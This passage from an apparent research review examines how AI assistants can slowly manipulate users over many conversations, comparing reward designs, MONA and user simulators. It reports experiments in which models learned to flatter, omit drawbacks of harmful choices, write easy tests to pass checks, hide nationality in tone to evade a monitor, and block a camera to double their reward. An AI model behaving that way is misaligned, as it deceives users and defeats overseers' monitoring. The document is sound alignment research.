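This measure can detect a misleading reply that contains no false statement. Across 60 conversations, it correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, compared with 0.61 for the share of messages containing false statements. A measure of how much the buyer's beliefs had moved in either direction correlated at 0.74, which is hard to distinguish from 0.79 with so few conversations.

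The results also illustrate how success at a task can conflict with accurate beliefs. On the house task, Llama-3.1-70B had a misalignment score of 0.67 with instruction tuning and 0.20 without it. On a nutrition task, where the model encouraged a patient to live healthily, tuning reduced the score from 0.52 to 0.33. The tuned model may simply be better at selling, so its higher score on the house task doesn't prove that its training rewarded deception.

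The researchers then used belief misalignment as a training signal for Llama-3.1-8B on the house task. The trained model scored 0.11 for misalignment, 77.6% below the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49 and 74% below the 0.42 of the untuned model that training started from. Its task reward was 0.40, about a quarter below the instruction-tuned model's 0.53, although the researchers report no significant sacrifice. Supervised training on a filtered set of conversations lowered misalignment to 0.25, more than half of the improvement, with almost no loss in task reward (0.52).

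This is the only one of the five experiments that trains directly against misleading a listener. Its main weakness is that the researchers used the same measure for training and testing, on one task with a simulated buyer. A policy can learn to score well with the simulated buyer, or with the model that estimates the buyer's beliefs, without informing real people any better.

In the sister example, suppose the developer's simulation specifies that the sister is not malicious, so φ = 0. The woman's confidence that her sister is malicious rises from 0.30 to 0.60, which widens the gap by 0.30. The signal detects this drift even if every reply was warm and literally true. But the formula divides the change by the number of messages, so the score is 0.005 over sixty evenings, while the same rise over ten evenings would score 0.03. Unless later rescaling reverses this, a slow drift counts for less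 than a fast one, so the total change is a better measure of cumulative influence.

If the sister is instead malicious, φ = 1. The same rise then closes the gap by 0.30, and training rewards the same sixty replies. The assistant may have had no better evidence this time, since it heard only the woman's account in both cases. A developer could train on many simulated families, some with a malicious sister and some without, so that always agreeing would not be a good policy.

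Even then, the formula has a flaw for questions that the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose the woman's account is equally consistent with several families, and the sister is malicious in 30% of them. If the woman's confidence matches the evidence, at 0.30, the average gap is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the assistant persuades her to lower her confidence to 0, the average gap falls to 0.30, so training would favour false certainty. Squaring the gap fixes this, because the average is then 0.21 at a confidence of 0.30 and 0.30 at a confidence of 0. The flaw matters much less for the house, because the seller knows its features.

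Squaring doesn't help if there is no truth to compare with. A simulation can specify who was invited to lunch, but not whether the woman should forgive her sister or how much distance is right for her. In real conversations, even the facts about the lunch may be unknown. Belief misalignment also doesn't measure reliance. If the woman's beliefs stayed accurate while she stopped talking to her husband, her aunt and her friends, her score would not change.

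### Charging for each push when it happens

The total change in the gap is the sum of its changes from evening to evening. If D_t is the gap after evening t, then

D_60 − D_0 = (D_1 − D_0) + (D_2 − D_1) + … + (D_60 − D_59)

A developer can therefore penalize each evening's reply for that evening's change instead of penalizing the total change at the end. This makes direct pushes easier to trace and prevents discounting from nearly eliminating the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that each slanted reply earns a reward of 0.1 for warmth and raises the woman's confidence by 0.5 points, and that the developer sets a fixed penalty per point. If the penalty applies every evening, slanting lowers the total reward once the penalty exceeds 0.2 per point. If it applies only on evening 60 and γ is 0.9, the penalty has to be about 17 per point for the whole slanted series to have a lower discounted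 reward, measured from the first evening, than not slanting.

Applying a penalty every evening doesn't account for delayed effects. If a remark on evening 3 leads to the missed birthday on evening 20, the penalty falls on the reply from evening 20. Simulating longer continuations could link some of these effects to the earlier remark, but it would take more compute.

When the truth is unknown, the developer can partly replace it with the control used for measurement. The same simulated woman also talks to a fair assistant, and the developer penalises the tested assistant for the difference in outcomes. If she still consults four people after sixty evenings with the fair assistant but only one after sixty with the slanted assistant, the penalty can count the loss of three people, which no measure of belief would include. Someone still has to decide which assistant counts as fair, and if that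 assistant is slanted, training will reproduce its slant. None of the five experiments used such a penalty or followed a user from one session to the next, so it is unknown whether the reductions in deception within one conversation would carry over to two months of conversations.

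## Whether a longer horizon gives the model a reason to manipulate

A training reward can penalise harm that takes two months to appear only if it counts what happens over those two months. But a model that earns reward from a user's later reactions also gains by changing the user so that she reacts better. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more, and therefore about whether a longer horizon makes cumulative manipulation more or less likely.

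### The case for counting later effects

*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying people's use of AI over time, proposes turning long-run measurements, such as signs that users are losing skills, into rewards or firm limits. Training would then penalise a slow worsening of people's preferences.

Clickbait gains a click today but makes users trust the platform less. A system that optimises only the next click keeps choosing it, while one with a longer horizon can learn that it loses more clicks than it gains. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A long horizon also lets a model learn helpful kinds of influence that take many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

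### The case against

The clickbait argument works because the harm eventually lowers the user's ratings or clicks. If the influence raises them instead, a longer horizon gives the model more reward for it. The learning algorithm treats a user's changing preferences like any other part of the environment that affects future reward.

Manipulation often lowers the model's reward at first, since a user may dislike the first attempts. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences, one action switches her irreversibly from the first to the second, and nothing is random. The reward for each step is how she rates it at the time. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch, because the gain over the remaining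 steps outweighs the initial loss. The theorem describes optimal policies, which training may never find.

A longer horizon also lets a model learn more kinds of manipulation. A model can't learn a manipulation that takes twenty replies if its training horizon is ten.

### Ten periods of honesty or flattery

A small example with invented numbers shows how both arguments can be right. An assistant talks to the woman for ten periods and follows a fixed policy of either honesty or flattery. Honesty earns 6 per period, or 60 in total.

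In case A, flattery earns 7 in the first period. The woman then comes to depend on it, and it earns 10 in each of the other nine periods, for a total of 97. By her original preferences, those nine periods are worth only 4 each, for a total of 43. Case B is the same except that flattery earns only 5 at first, so the totals are 95 and 41. In case C, which resembles clickbait, flattery earns 7 at first, but she tires of it and rates each later period 4. Her preferences haven't changed, so the total is 43 by both her original and her later preferences.

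| | Counts only the first period | Counts all ten periods as she rates them at the time | Counts all ten by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: she becomes dependent | 7 against 6: flatters | 97 against 60: flatters | 43 against 60: honest |
| Case B: as A, but flattery starts badly | 5 against 6: honest | 95 against 60: flatters | 41 against 60: honest |
| Case C: she tires of flattery | 7 against 6: flatters | 43 against 60: honest | 43 against 60: honest |

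A longer horizon stops the model from manipulating in case C, leads it to manipulate in case B and makes no difference in case A. In case B, flattery loses one point at first and gains four in every later period, so it yields a net gain even with a horizon of two. Discounting later rewards hardly helps, because flattery still yields a net gain at any discount factor above about 0.2. A factor of 0.9 nearly eliminates the effect of a penalty on the sixtieth evening but leaves the incentive to flatter intact.

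Which case applies can depend on what the developer measures. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm models lost most of their lead in engagement ratings over the month, which is a shift toward case C, but they still increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. A reward based on ratings would have given warm models a smaller advantage over time, while one based on whether people came back might have given them a larger one.

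Case A is also a reason not to rely on short horizons, and experimental evidence supports this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users in conversations of only one or two turns. In a one-turn therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In a two-turn setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the assistant higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers call the two-turn setup unrealistic, but it shows that a second turn can be enough for a model to get higher ratings by changing what the user does.

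### A model of a person whose preferences change

The third column of the table differs from the second only in whose preferences do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model around this choice. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) allows the reward function to change too:

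M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states", which include whatever affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change both. R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the reward a person in state θ would assign to a step.

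Any version of the person can judge any step, including steps taken when she is in a different state. The woman in her original state can judge what the assistant does after she becomes dependent, and the dependent woman can judge how it treated her at the start. Often no policy is best by the standards of every reachable version, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. The developer has to choose a function U that scores whole trajectories, and this choice determines whose standards count.

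By the model's definition, a policy influences the person if her preferences evolve differently under it than under an assistant that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices of U. The last column below applies each to cases A and B, assuming the woman's preferences would stay the same if she had an honest assistant or none.

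| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness | Choice in cases A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please | Flattery in both |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, for every step | Ignores what she wanted before the influence | Flattery in both |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start, for every step | Can lock in early preferences | Honesty in both |
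| Natural shifts reward | Hers as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that course | Honesty in both |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the policy may not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits little except inaction | Honesty in both |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for this step alone | Permits influence that pays at once, and limits ability | Flattery in A, honesty in B |
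| Privileged reward | One version of her that the developer selects | Someone has to select it | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often permits only inaction | Honesty, or no assistant at all |

Final reward gives a model the most freedom to influence people, because a person judges the outcome only after the model has changed them. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF close to final reward. A rater compares replies after reading them, when a reply may already have flattered or misled the rater.

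ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is their own proposal for avoiding this. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person that some policy could produce finds it at least as good as inaction. Among the qualifying policies, the developer picks one where no other is better for one version without being worse for another. But these versions include the dependent woman, even if the assistant being judged would never make her dependent. If she would rather have no assistant than an honest one, the honest one doesn't qualify.

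Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That question is reasonable for a companion app, but it doesn't help someone training a general assistant that people already tell about their families. Inaction is also hard to define for a chatbot, since refusing to discuss the sister could influence the woman too.

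### When a person changes for good reasons

Judging by original preferences gives the right answer in all three cases of the ten-period example, but it can also count against honest persuasion. In a variant of case B with the same numbers, the woman starts out sure that the quarrel is entirely her sister's fault. One assistant answers truthfully but never questions this, and earns 6 each period. Another asks her, with reasons, about her own part in the quarrel. She rates the first period 5, but she comes to think the questions were fair and values each later period at 10. By her original preferences, those later periods are worth 4 each.

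Again, the assistant that asks totals 95 by her ratings at the time and 41 by her original preferences, while the one that never asks totals 60 by both. A model judged by her original preferences therefore never asks, and its total by her ratings at the time is 35 points lower than if it had asked.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two examples. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but appreciates the nudges once she has energy. Most people would probably side with the original Bob and the later Diana. The two problems are mathematically identical, so no general rule based only on the preferences and how they change can give both of those answers.

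The missing information is how the change came about. The woman who changed her mind did so for reasons she could examine, while the flattered one did not. A developer could add this to the model, for example by having a judge mark whether each reply gives her evidence or bypasses her judgement. But the judge would again have to assess single replies, and fair agreement may use the same words as slanted agreement.

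Original preferences may also be the result of earlier influence. If the woman comes to a new assistant already dependent on another one's flattery, she already wants more of it. Asking her every few months what she wants may not help, because she may keep asking for the flattery she is used to.

Scoring by a person's original preferences doesn't always remove the incentive to influence them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A model that maximises his original preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

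Kanwal and Tran suggest keeping the goal of well-being but restricting how a system may change a person. One restriction is that the person must endorse how things went, judged by their final preferences. By itself, this would allow the flattery in case B, because the dependent woman is content. Another restriction limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments, which could rule out flattery that pleases the woman each evening but damages a family tie she values. They would also limit how far a system shifts beliefs or preferences, but this restricts good changes as much as bad ones. They present the framework as a sketch, and someone would still have to set every limit.

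### Rewarding a forecast

Another approach keeps the training horizon short and asks an overseer to look ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and everything that follows, whereas MONA chooses each action to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. A model can then learn far-sighted behaviour, but only if the overseer recognises it as useful. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that will pay off three turns later, because training doesn't pass that later reward back to the earlier action.

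The researchers tested this in three settings, and in each they gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards.

In the first, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, earning reward when the code passed those tests. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but higher on a separate set of good tests.

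The second setting is closer to slanted conversation. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The data was invented so that nationality always predicted the right answer. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Each summary looked acceptable to the monitor. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the application didn't affect its decisions. The results were much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the monitor had little effect on the model's behaviour.

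The third setting was a small grid where an agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The agent was supposed to push in one box, but it could score twice by blocking the camera. It was more likely to do this when trained with a longer horizon. When the overseer's forecasts were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

### Forecasts that depend on outcomes

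MONA's protection depends on where the forecast comes from. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried an approval score based on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The trained model again learned to hint at nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to the hints. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on its observed consequences.

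By that reasoning, several of the reward signals for multi-turn training would lose much of the protection. COLLABLLM scores a reply by simulated continuations that the model itself helps to write, and Farquhar and colleagues say that if the simulator were perfect, this kind of approval would create incentives similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. IterPO uses a forecast learned from how logged conversations ended, which also depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues criticise hindsight feedback for the same reason. They accept that it targets sycophancy within a single step, but argue that it leaves room for tricks that take several steps. Liang and colleagues' shopping results are still good evidence that hindsight feedback helps with the single-step problem, so the choice depends partly on which problem worries a developer more.

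A later test suggests that a good forecast is hard to learn. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first checked the original data from the grid. In 91.5% of runs, the agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice. MONA with perfect forecasts never did this and completed the task as intended in 99.9% of runs. Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with those of simple trained classifiers. The best version never cheated but did the task properly in only 11.9% of runs. Its lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails has few opportunities to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most used a single random seed.

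### What an overseer of conversations would have to know

Heath considers MONA's short horizon well suited to systems that slowly shift people's preferences, but thinks the main difficulty is getting approval to reflect what is really valuable to the user. The ten-period example shows why. In case A, flattery's immediate reward is one point higher than honesty's. If the overseer judges the other nine periods by the woman's original preferences, the forecast is 36 for flattery and 54 for honesty, and the model trained with MONA is honest. If the overseer instead forecasts her future ratings, flattery gets 90 and honesty 54, and the model flatters. Under MONA, the overseer therefore decides which of her preferences count.

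The forecast doesn't have to be accurate. In case A, an overseer who predicted only two of the 18 points of lost value would still push the model towards honesty. The slow version of the sister example is harder, because the overseer has to mark down every slanted reply by more than its warmth adds to the score, for an effect that raters can barely detect.

To do this, the overseer would need to read across sessions and know what the woman believed at the start. It would also need to know how people in her position respond to such replies and what the assistant is likely to say next. The woman shouldn't be the overseer, since the earlier replies have influenced her. The overseer could presumably learn from trials of other assistants, such as Kirk and colleagues', because MONA only rules out scoring a reply by what followed it.

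Single-turn preference training is already short-sighted in this sense, so MONA might amount to asking raters a better question, such as which reply will leave the user better off in two months. The MTPO teaching experiment suggests that this may not be enough. Its judge of single replies was told to consider the whole conversation, but that didn't make up for not seeing it.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy within a single reply. The model can still gain by making a reply look better to the overseer than it is. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model may pursue goals its training didn't directly reward.

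In early 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it on current systems, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking, and MONA may make a model less capable. They made an exception for very important properties that developers don't trust their monitors to check. A slant that adds half a point each evening could well fall under that exception.

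## Building simulated users and testing whether they behave like people

Several rewards for multi-turn training depend on how a simulated user reacts, so the choice of simulator affects what the assistant learns. Training will penalise a harmless reply if it makes the simulated woman more confident that her sister is malicious, even though it wouldn't affect a real woman. It will also fail to penalise a slanted reply that would sway a real woman but not the simulated one.

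### Telling a model to play the user

The usual method is to prompt an ordinary assistant model to act as a person. The prompt describes what the user wants and sometimes adds a persona, such as an age, a job and some opinions. This needs no human data and gives the developer a lot of control. For example, the developer can specify that the sister forgot to send the invitation and that the woman's confidence starts at 30.

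The drawback is that developers trained these models to be clear, helpful and agreeable, and the models keep those habits when they play a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), simulated users asked an assistant a factual question. The assistant said it wasn't sure and suggested something else, such as talking about unusual instruments when the user had asked who sang a song. GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to its question in 71% of 2,000 cases, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 89%. In another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o dropped the user role and tried to answer its own question 61% of the time.

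The first of these tests is a mild measure of whether a simulated user resists steering, and the researchers had no human figure to compare it with. A simulator that gives in more easily than people do will make an assistant seem more manipulative than it is, and one that resists more than people do will hide manipulation.

### Training on what real users wrote

Naous and colleagues' alternative, UserLM-8b, is trained on real conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. It predicts each message from the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's goal. It also learns when to end the conversation, which assistants prompted to play users rarely do. The researchers trained it on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They started from a model trained only to continue text, because starting from an assistant gave worse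 results.

A detector of AI-written text gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. In the steering test, UserLM-8b stuck to its question in 95% of cases.

GPT-4o solved 57.4% of coding and maths tasks when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not run the tasks with people. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, which may explain some of the difference.

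Training on real messages mainly improves a simulated user's wording and pacing, and it gives the developer no direct control over what the simulated user believes. UserLM-8b is also trained on separate conversations, so its training data has no examples of how someone changes from one conversation to the next.

### Training on users' thoughts, or on passing as human

Chat logs don't record what users were thinking. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset called ThoughtTrace, in which people explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. The paper's simulator, also called MIMESIS, learns to write a private thought before each public message. The researchers then trained it to display 13 behaviours common in real conversations, such as hiding a requirement, gradually changing its demands or refusing to clarify. On a benchmark that compares simulated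 conversations with real ones, the larger version scored 94.0 out of 100, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

A simulated user's private thoughts could be useful for studying slow influence. A tester could track the simulated woman's opinion of her sister without asking about it. But the model produces these thoughts by imitating what people report about themselves, and people may not know when flattery has swayed them.

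Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to pass as a particular person. A judge model reads that person's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one generated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated message seems clearly human). The reward is

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

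The cap at 5 is there because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than the real person did. But a 4 is a tie, so the simulator still earns slightly more for beating the real person than for matching them.

Next, 360 people tried to pick the real message. On chat data, they picked the simulator's message 57% of the time. A perfect simulator would score 50%, and a version trained only to imitate real messages came close, at 49%. On Reddit comments, the Turing-trained simulator scored 50% and the imitation-only version 41%. The test covers only one message at a time, following a real history, so a simulator could pass every time and still change its mind about the sister far too easily over sixty evenings.

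### 530 people and their simulated twins

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared people with simulated versions of themselves. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama side by side, without knowing which was which, on four kinds of topic, including controversial issues and emotional well-being. One version was the standard model, one was fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, one was also adapted to the individual's ratings, and one received a description of the person in its prompt. The researchers then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment as each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated wishes for AI behaviour.

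The human results add to the evidence about preference data. People preferred both fine-tuned models to the standard one, by 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning also raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63 points on ten-point scales scored by GPT-5.4. After adjusting for length and other traits, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 1.11 points higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking. By these estimates, the added sycophancy accounts for about 1 point of the fine-tuned models' advantage and the added relationship-seeking for about 0.7. More specific answers account for about 2 points, so flattery was not the main reason people preferred the fine-tuned models. These are associations, though, and participants gave their ratings within minutes of the conversation.

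The simulated twins ranked the four models in the same overall order as the people did, with a correlation of 0.98. A correlation that high is less impressive with only four models to rank. The twins were much worse at predicting individuals.

| | People | Simulated twins |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the person's favourite model (chance is 25%) | 68.8% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the person's full ranking (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.57 | 0.11 |
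| Sycophancy of user messages (1 to 10) | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking in user messages (1 to 10) | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Naturalness of user messages (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Ranked the first-placed model best | 24.1% | 44.9% |

The "People" figures in the first two rows compare each person's ranking with their own ratings from the same session, so they measure how consistent people are with themselves. When the twins read the person's actual conversations instead of holding their own, they picked the right favourite 40.1% of the time, still far below 68.8%.

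The sycophancy scores rate how sycophantic the users were, not the assistants. Real people almost never flattered the chatbot, and 90% of their scores were the minimum of 1. The twins regularly agreed with the chatbot and praised it. They also resembled one another much more than the real participants did, especially when talking about emotional well-being. A developer who simulated a thousand women with family quarrels in this way might find that many of them behaved almost identically.

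### When users and models flatter each other

The most important difference for cumulative influence is in how users and models respond to each other. Kirk and colleagues scored every message for sycophancy and estimated how one party's score predicted the other's at the next turn, controlling for the other's previous score.

| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the model's sycophancy on the user's | 0.057 | 0.057 |
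| Effect of the user's sycophancy on the model's | 0.151 | −0.084 |

With real users, the model and the user each became more sycophantic after the other did, but with simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. In the sister example, if a real woman thanked the assistant for finally seeing her side, the assistant might then agree with her more. If the simulated woman said the same thing, it might become more even-handed.

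The coefficients are small, but their effect depends on how long each party keeps up its behaviour. Suppose something pushes the model's sycophancy up by one point every turn, and each party carries over a share a of its own score to the next turn. If b is the user's effect on the model and c is the model's effect on the user, the model's sycophancy eventually settles this many points above where it started:

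(1 − a) / ((1 − a)² − bc)

With an illustrative carry-over (a) of 0.5, the rise is 2.07 points with real users and 1.96 with simulated ones. With a carry-over of 0.8, the rise is 6.4 points with real users and 4.5 with simulated ones. In logs from people who reported harm, the chatbot's strongest accumulated influence was on its own later replies, so a high carry-over is plausible, at least in conversations like those.

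Comparing the tested assistant with a fair control doesn't remove this error. If the simulated woman is too agreeable, she will be too agreeable with both assistants, and much of the effect will cancel out in the comparison. But reversed feedback changes how each assistant responds to her, so it won't cancel out, and a test could miss an escalation that would occur with real users. Training would have the same problem, since a policy can't learn to avoid a spiral that never develops in the simulation.

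The relationship-seeking results are also worrying for measuring reliance. Real users became more relationship-seeking after the model did, with a coefficient of 0.074, but simulated users started out warm and stayed warm whatever the model did. A test with simulated users could therefore miss an assistant that draws people into attachment.

These results come from conversations that mostly lasted about five turns, and the estimates are correlations. The researchers also note that GPT-4o with a simple persona prompt is a common but basic method, so a better simulator might behave differently. They think the models behaved differently in simulation partly because simulated users talk differently than real ones, in content or style. If so, a simulator's writing style can change how the assistant behaves.

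### Customer service with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The people and simulators followed the same task instructions and dealt with the same AI agent. An index from 0 to 100 averaged six measures of similarity to humans, including style, how much information users gave at once, their reactions to problems, the agent's success rate and the users' ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

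Simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. People also used more accusatory language, such as "This is ridiculous". The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

Simulated feedback was too positive as well. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had held with the agent, it gave far higher scores than they did for how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again, but slightly lower scores for whether the task was complete. Inflating the score of every reply equally would do little harm, because training uses differences between scores. But if a simulator keeps giving high scores where a person would get annoyed, training loses a signal that the assistant has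 gone too far.

More capable models do not reliably simulate people more faithfully. In most model families, though not OpenAI's GPT models, a higher ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better assistant, did not reliably predict a higher index score. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings about how people differ from simulators moved some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour closer to people's but lowered its index score from 70.9 to 64.6.

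UserLM-8b did badly here, scoring 62.0 against GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Learning from real messages evidently doesn't guarantee realism in a detailed role-play, and the sister example requires following a detailed script. MIMESIS might do better. In Phan and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, purpose-built simulators gave success rates within about 10 points of the human figure, while leading commercial models exceeded it by about 20. However, the human figure they use for a GPT-5.5 agent, 63.6%, is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If they reused it, some of the gap could come from the change of agent.

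### Whether a better simulator trains a better assistant

An unrealistic simulator might still be good enough for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of the same small assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a model prompted to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, much as UserLM-8b was. The reward was the judges' score for a whole conversation of up to five turns.

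They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. The participants chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with real-message simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with real-message simulator, against trained with prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
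| Trained with prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

The assistant trained with the prompted simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that same simulator, up from 68.5 before training. The improvement almost disappeared when the assistant was tested with people. A developer who looked only at the simulated scores would have thought the training had worked very well.

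Making the prompted simulator more realistic improved the trained assistant somewhat. On an automated benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's first message raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas such as an impatient user raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the real-message simulator won 68.4% of the time. Using a larger model for the prompted simulator brought no significant gain, but using a larger one for the real-message simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%.

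Prompted simulators can be useful for training. COLLABLLM, which scores replies by simulating how the conversation would continue, also used one, and people were more satisfied with its assistant than with the original model. Differences in the reward, the tasks or the models could explain why the two results differ, so Suh and colleagues' 50.6% may not hold in other setups.

More importantly, their human test measured which reply people preferred at each turn, a short-term judgement that can favour a slanted assistant. A more realistic simulator lets training find what works on real people, which may include flattery if the reward favours being liked. The study is good evidence that realistic simulators make training transfer better, but it did not test whether the transferred behaviour is good for users. Phan and colleagues also found that assistants trained with MIMESIS did better with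 nine unfamiliar simulators than those trained with GPT-5.5, but they report no test with people. None of these experiments trained an assistant to avoid manipulation and then checked the result with real users.

### An acceptance test

Before training against manipulation, a developer should check that the simulator matches people on the behaviours that determine how influence builds up, not only that it sounds human. The checks below would be a reasonable minimum.

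| What should match | Existing human data | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Average and spread of users' sycophancy, warmth and self-disclosure | PRISM-X | The assistant practises on conversations that real users rarely have |
| Effects of user and model on each other, in both directions | PRISM-X, over short conversations | Build-up looks too weak or too strong |
| Change in belief after flattery, compared with a plain reply | Little direct evidence | The penalty falls on the wrong replies |
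| Share of users who hold their position under pressure | Little direct evidence | Users look too easy or too hard to manipulate |
| Change in belief with a fair assistant | Control groups in persuasion experiments | The simulator's own drift looks like the assistant's influence |
| Change in liking and attachment over weeks | The month-long trial of warm and cold models | A first impression looks like a lasting effect |

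The third and fourth rows matter most and have the least data. PRISM-X estimated how users' sycophancy changes after a sycophantic reply, but not what they came to believe. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on harmful manipulation measured belief and found that manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs changed. A simulator whose user changes their beliefs at every such cue should therefore fail. CogManip's simulated users may have this problem, since their ratings for independent judgement fell almost in step with increases in the assistant's manipulation scores.

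A developer could collect the missing data with a randomised experiment. People would discuss a low-stakes disagreement with a chatbot and report their confidence in their own view. At a set point, the chatbot would give a plain reply, a flattering one or one that presses them to change their mind. They would then continue the conversation and report their confidence again. The simulator would go through the same conversations, and the developer would compare each kind of reply's effect on the simulator with its effect on people. The developer should tell participants afterwards what the chatbot was doing.

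Finding no significant difference between people and the simulator isn't a pass, because a small enough experiment would pass almost anything. The developer should choose the largest acceptable error first and show that the real one is smaller. To estimate the human effect of flattery to within 0.1 standard deviations either way, with 95% confidence, takes about

2 × 1.96² / 0.1² ≈ 770 people in each group

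If confidence before and after correlates at 0.8, measuring both reduces this to about 280. Small errors can also add up over a long simulation. In the sister example, if the simulator's estimate of the difference between a slanted and a fair reply is off by 0.1 points an evening, the total error after sixty evenings is 6 points.

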